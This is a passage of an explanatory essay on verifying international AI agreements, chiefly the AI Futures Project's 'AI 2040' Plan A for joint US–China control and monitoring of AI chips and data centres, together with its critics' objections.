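Another approach is to make a data centre bad at training. Computers training a large model together must exchange enormous updates, while a model that serves customers sends and receives mostly text. If a device limited each rack of computers to 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. Compressing the updates could reduce this delay, but nobody knows how well that would work for the largest models.

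Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks that some agreements on AI are workable and that research now could reduce the cost and security risks of verifying them. He is much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A government could therefore be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model in a rival's data centres and still know little about what the rival's drones could do.

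### Plan A

The fullest scheme of this kind is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China follow a recommended course, called Plan A, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach their agreement in 2029, and in 2035 they pause AI development at the level of the best human experts.

Neither government has to trust the other's word. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

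1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They locate existing chips by finding large data centres and following sales records.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

Daniel Kokotajlo's team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

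Plan A also requires developers to publish almost everything about how they train models, though customers' conversations would stay private. This goes much further than METR's report on Anthropic. Publication would let other companies and countries catch up, which Plan A intends, on the grounds that one project with a huge lead is dangerous. Plan A addresses Bostrom's worry about shared methods by limiting how fast anyone may advance AI, so the openness could be harmful if the limits failed.

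The plan also includes a form of agreed sabotage. Computing power would keep growing, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume at a faster pace than before. Each side might therefore hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two might build in third countries, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then destroy its rival's machines without bombing the rival's homeland. This makes MAIM's threat more reliable and less bloody, though a simple kill switch would also be easy to trigger by mistake.

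### Whether Plan A could work

The AI Futures Project assumes that China might hide some chips from inspectors. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The team puts the chance of such a project staying hidden and moving fast enough to win at under 10 per cent in its scenario. But its members had different intuitions about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* notes "substantial uncertainty" about the modelling.

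How much a secret project could do with hidden chips depends largely on how quickly algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a project with 1.5 per cent of the chips could do after about six years what the whole stock could do at the start. This rough calculation is not from Plan A, but it shows why Plan A favours progress that comes mainly from more chips rather than better algorithms. Under Plan A's rules on openness, the secret project could also use any improvement that a developer published.

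A critic commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would restrict what researchers can publish and put Chinese officials in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about the algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Sharing it only between the governments would help far fewer potential cheats than publishing it, but those two would be the ones with the most resources.

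A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could benefit from Plan A simply because it would slow the United States, so a hidden Chinese project would be a bonus and might not have to win. The AI Futures Project does think that a country losing the race would find an enforced tie attractive. That makes China more likely to sign, but it also gives Americans a reason to suspect China's motives, as Chinese commentators suspected Amodei's.

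In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the scheme removes the need for trust. Each government would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the people who settle disputes and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. He also argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep obeying as its power and leaders change. In Gan's model, the time to respond to a breakout shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply.

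Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet either. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years to get ready, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that companies still need to build the capacity to convert data centres so that they can serve customers but not train models. If fully automated research began before the equipment was ready, the two governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever the developers chose to disclose.

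Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it happened, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, a risk he accepts because he thinks the alternatives are worse.
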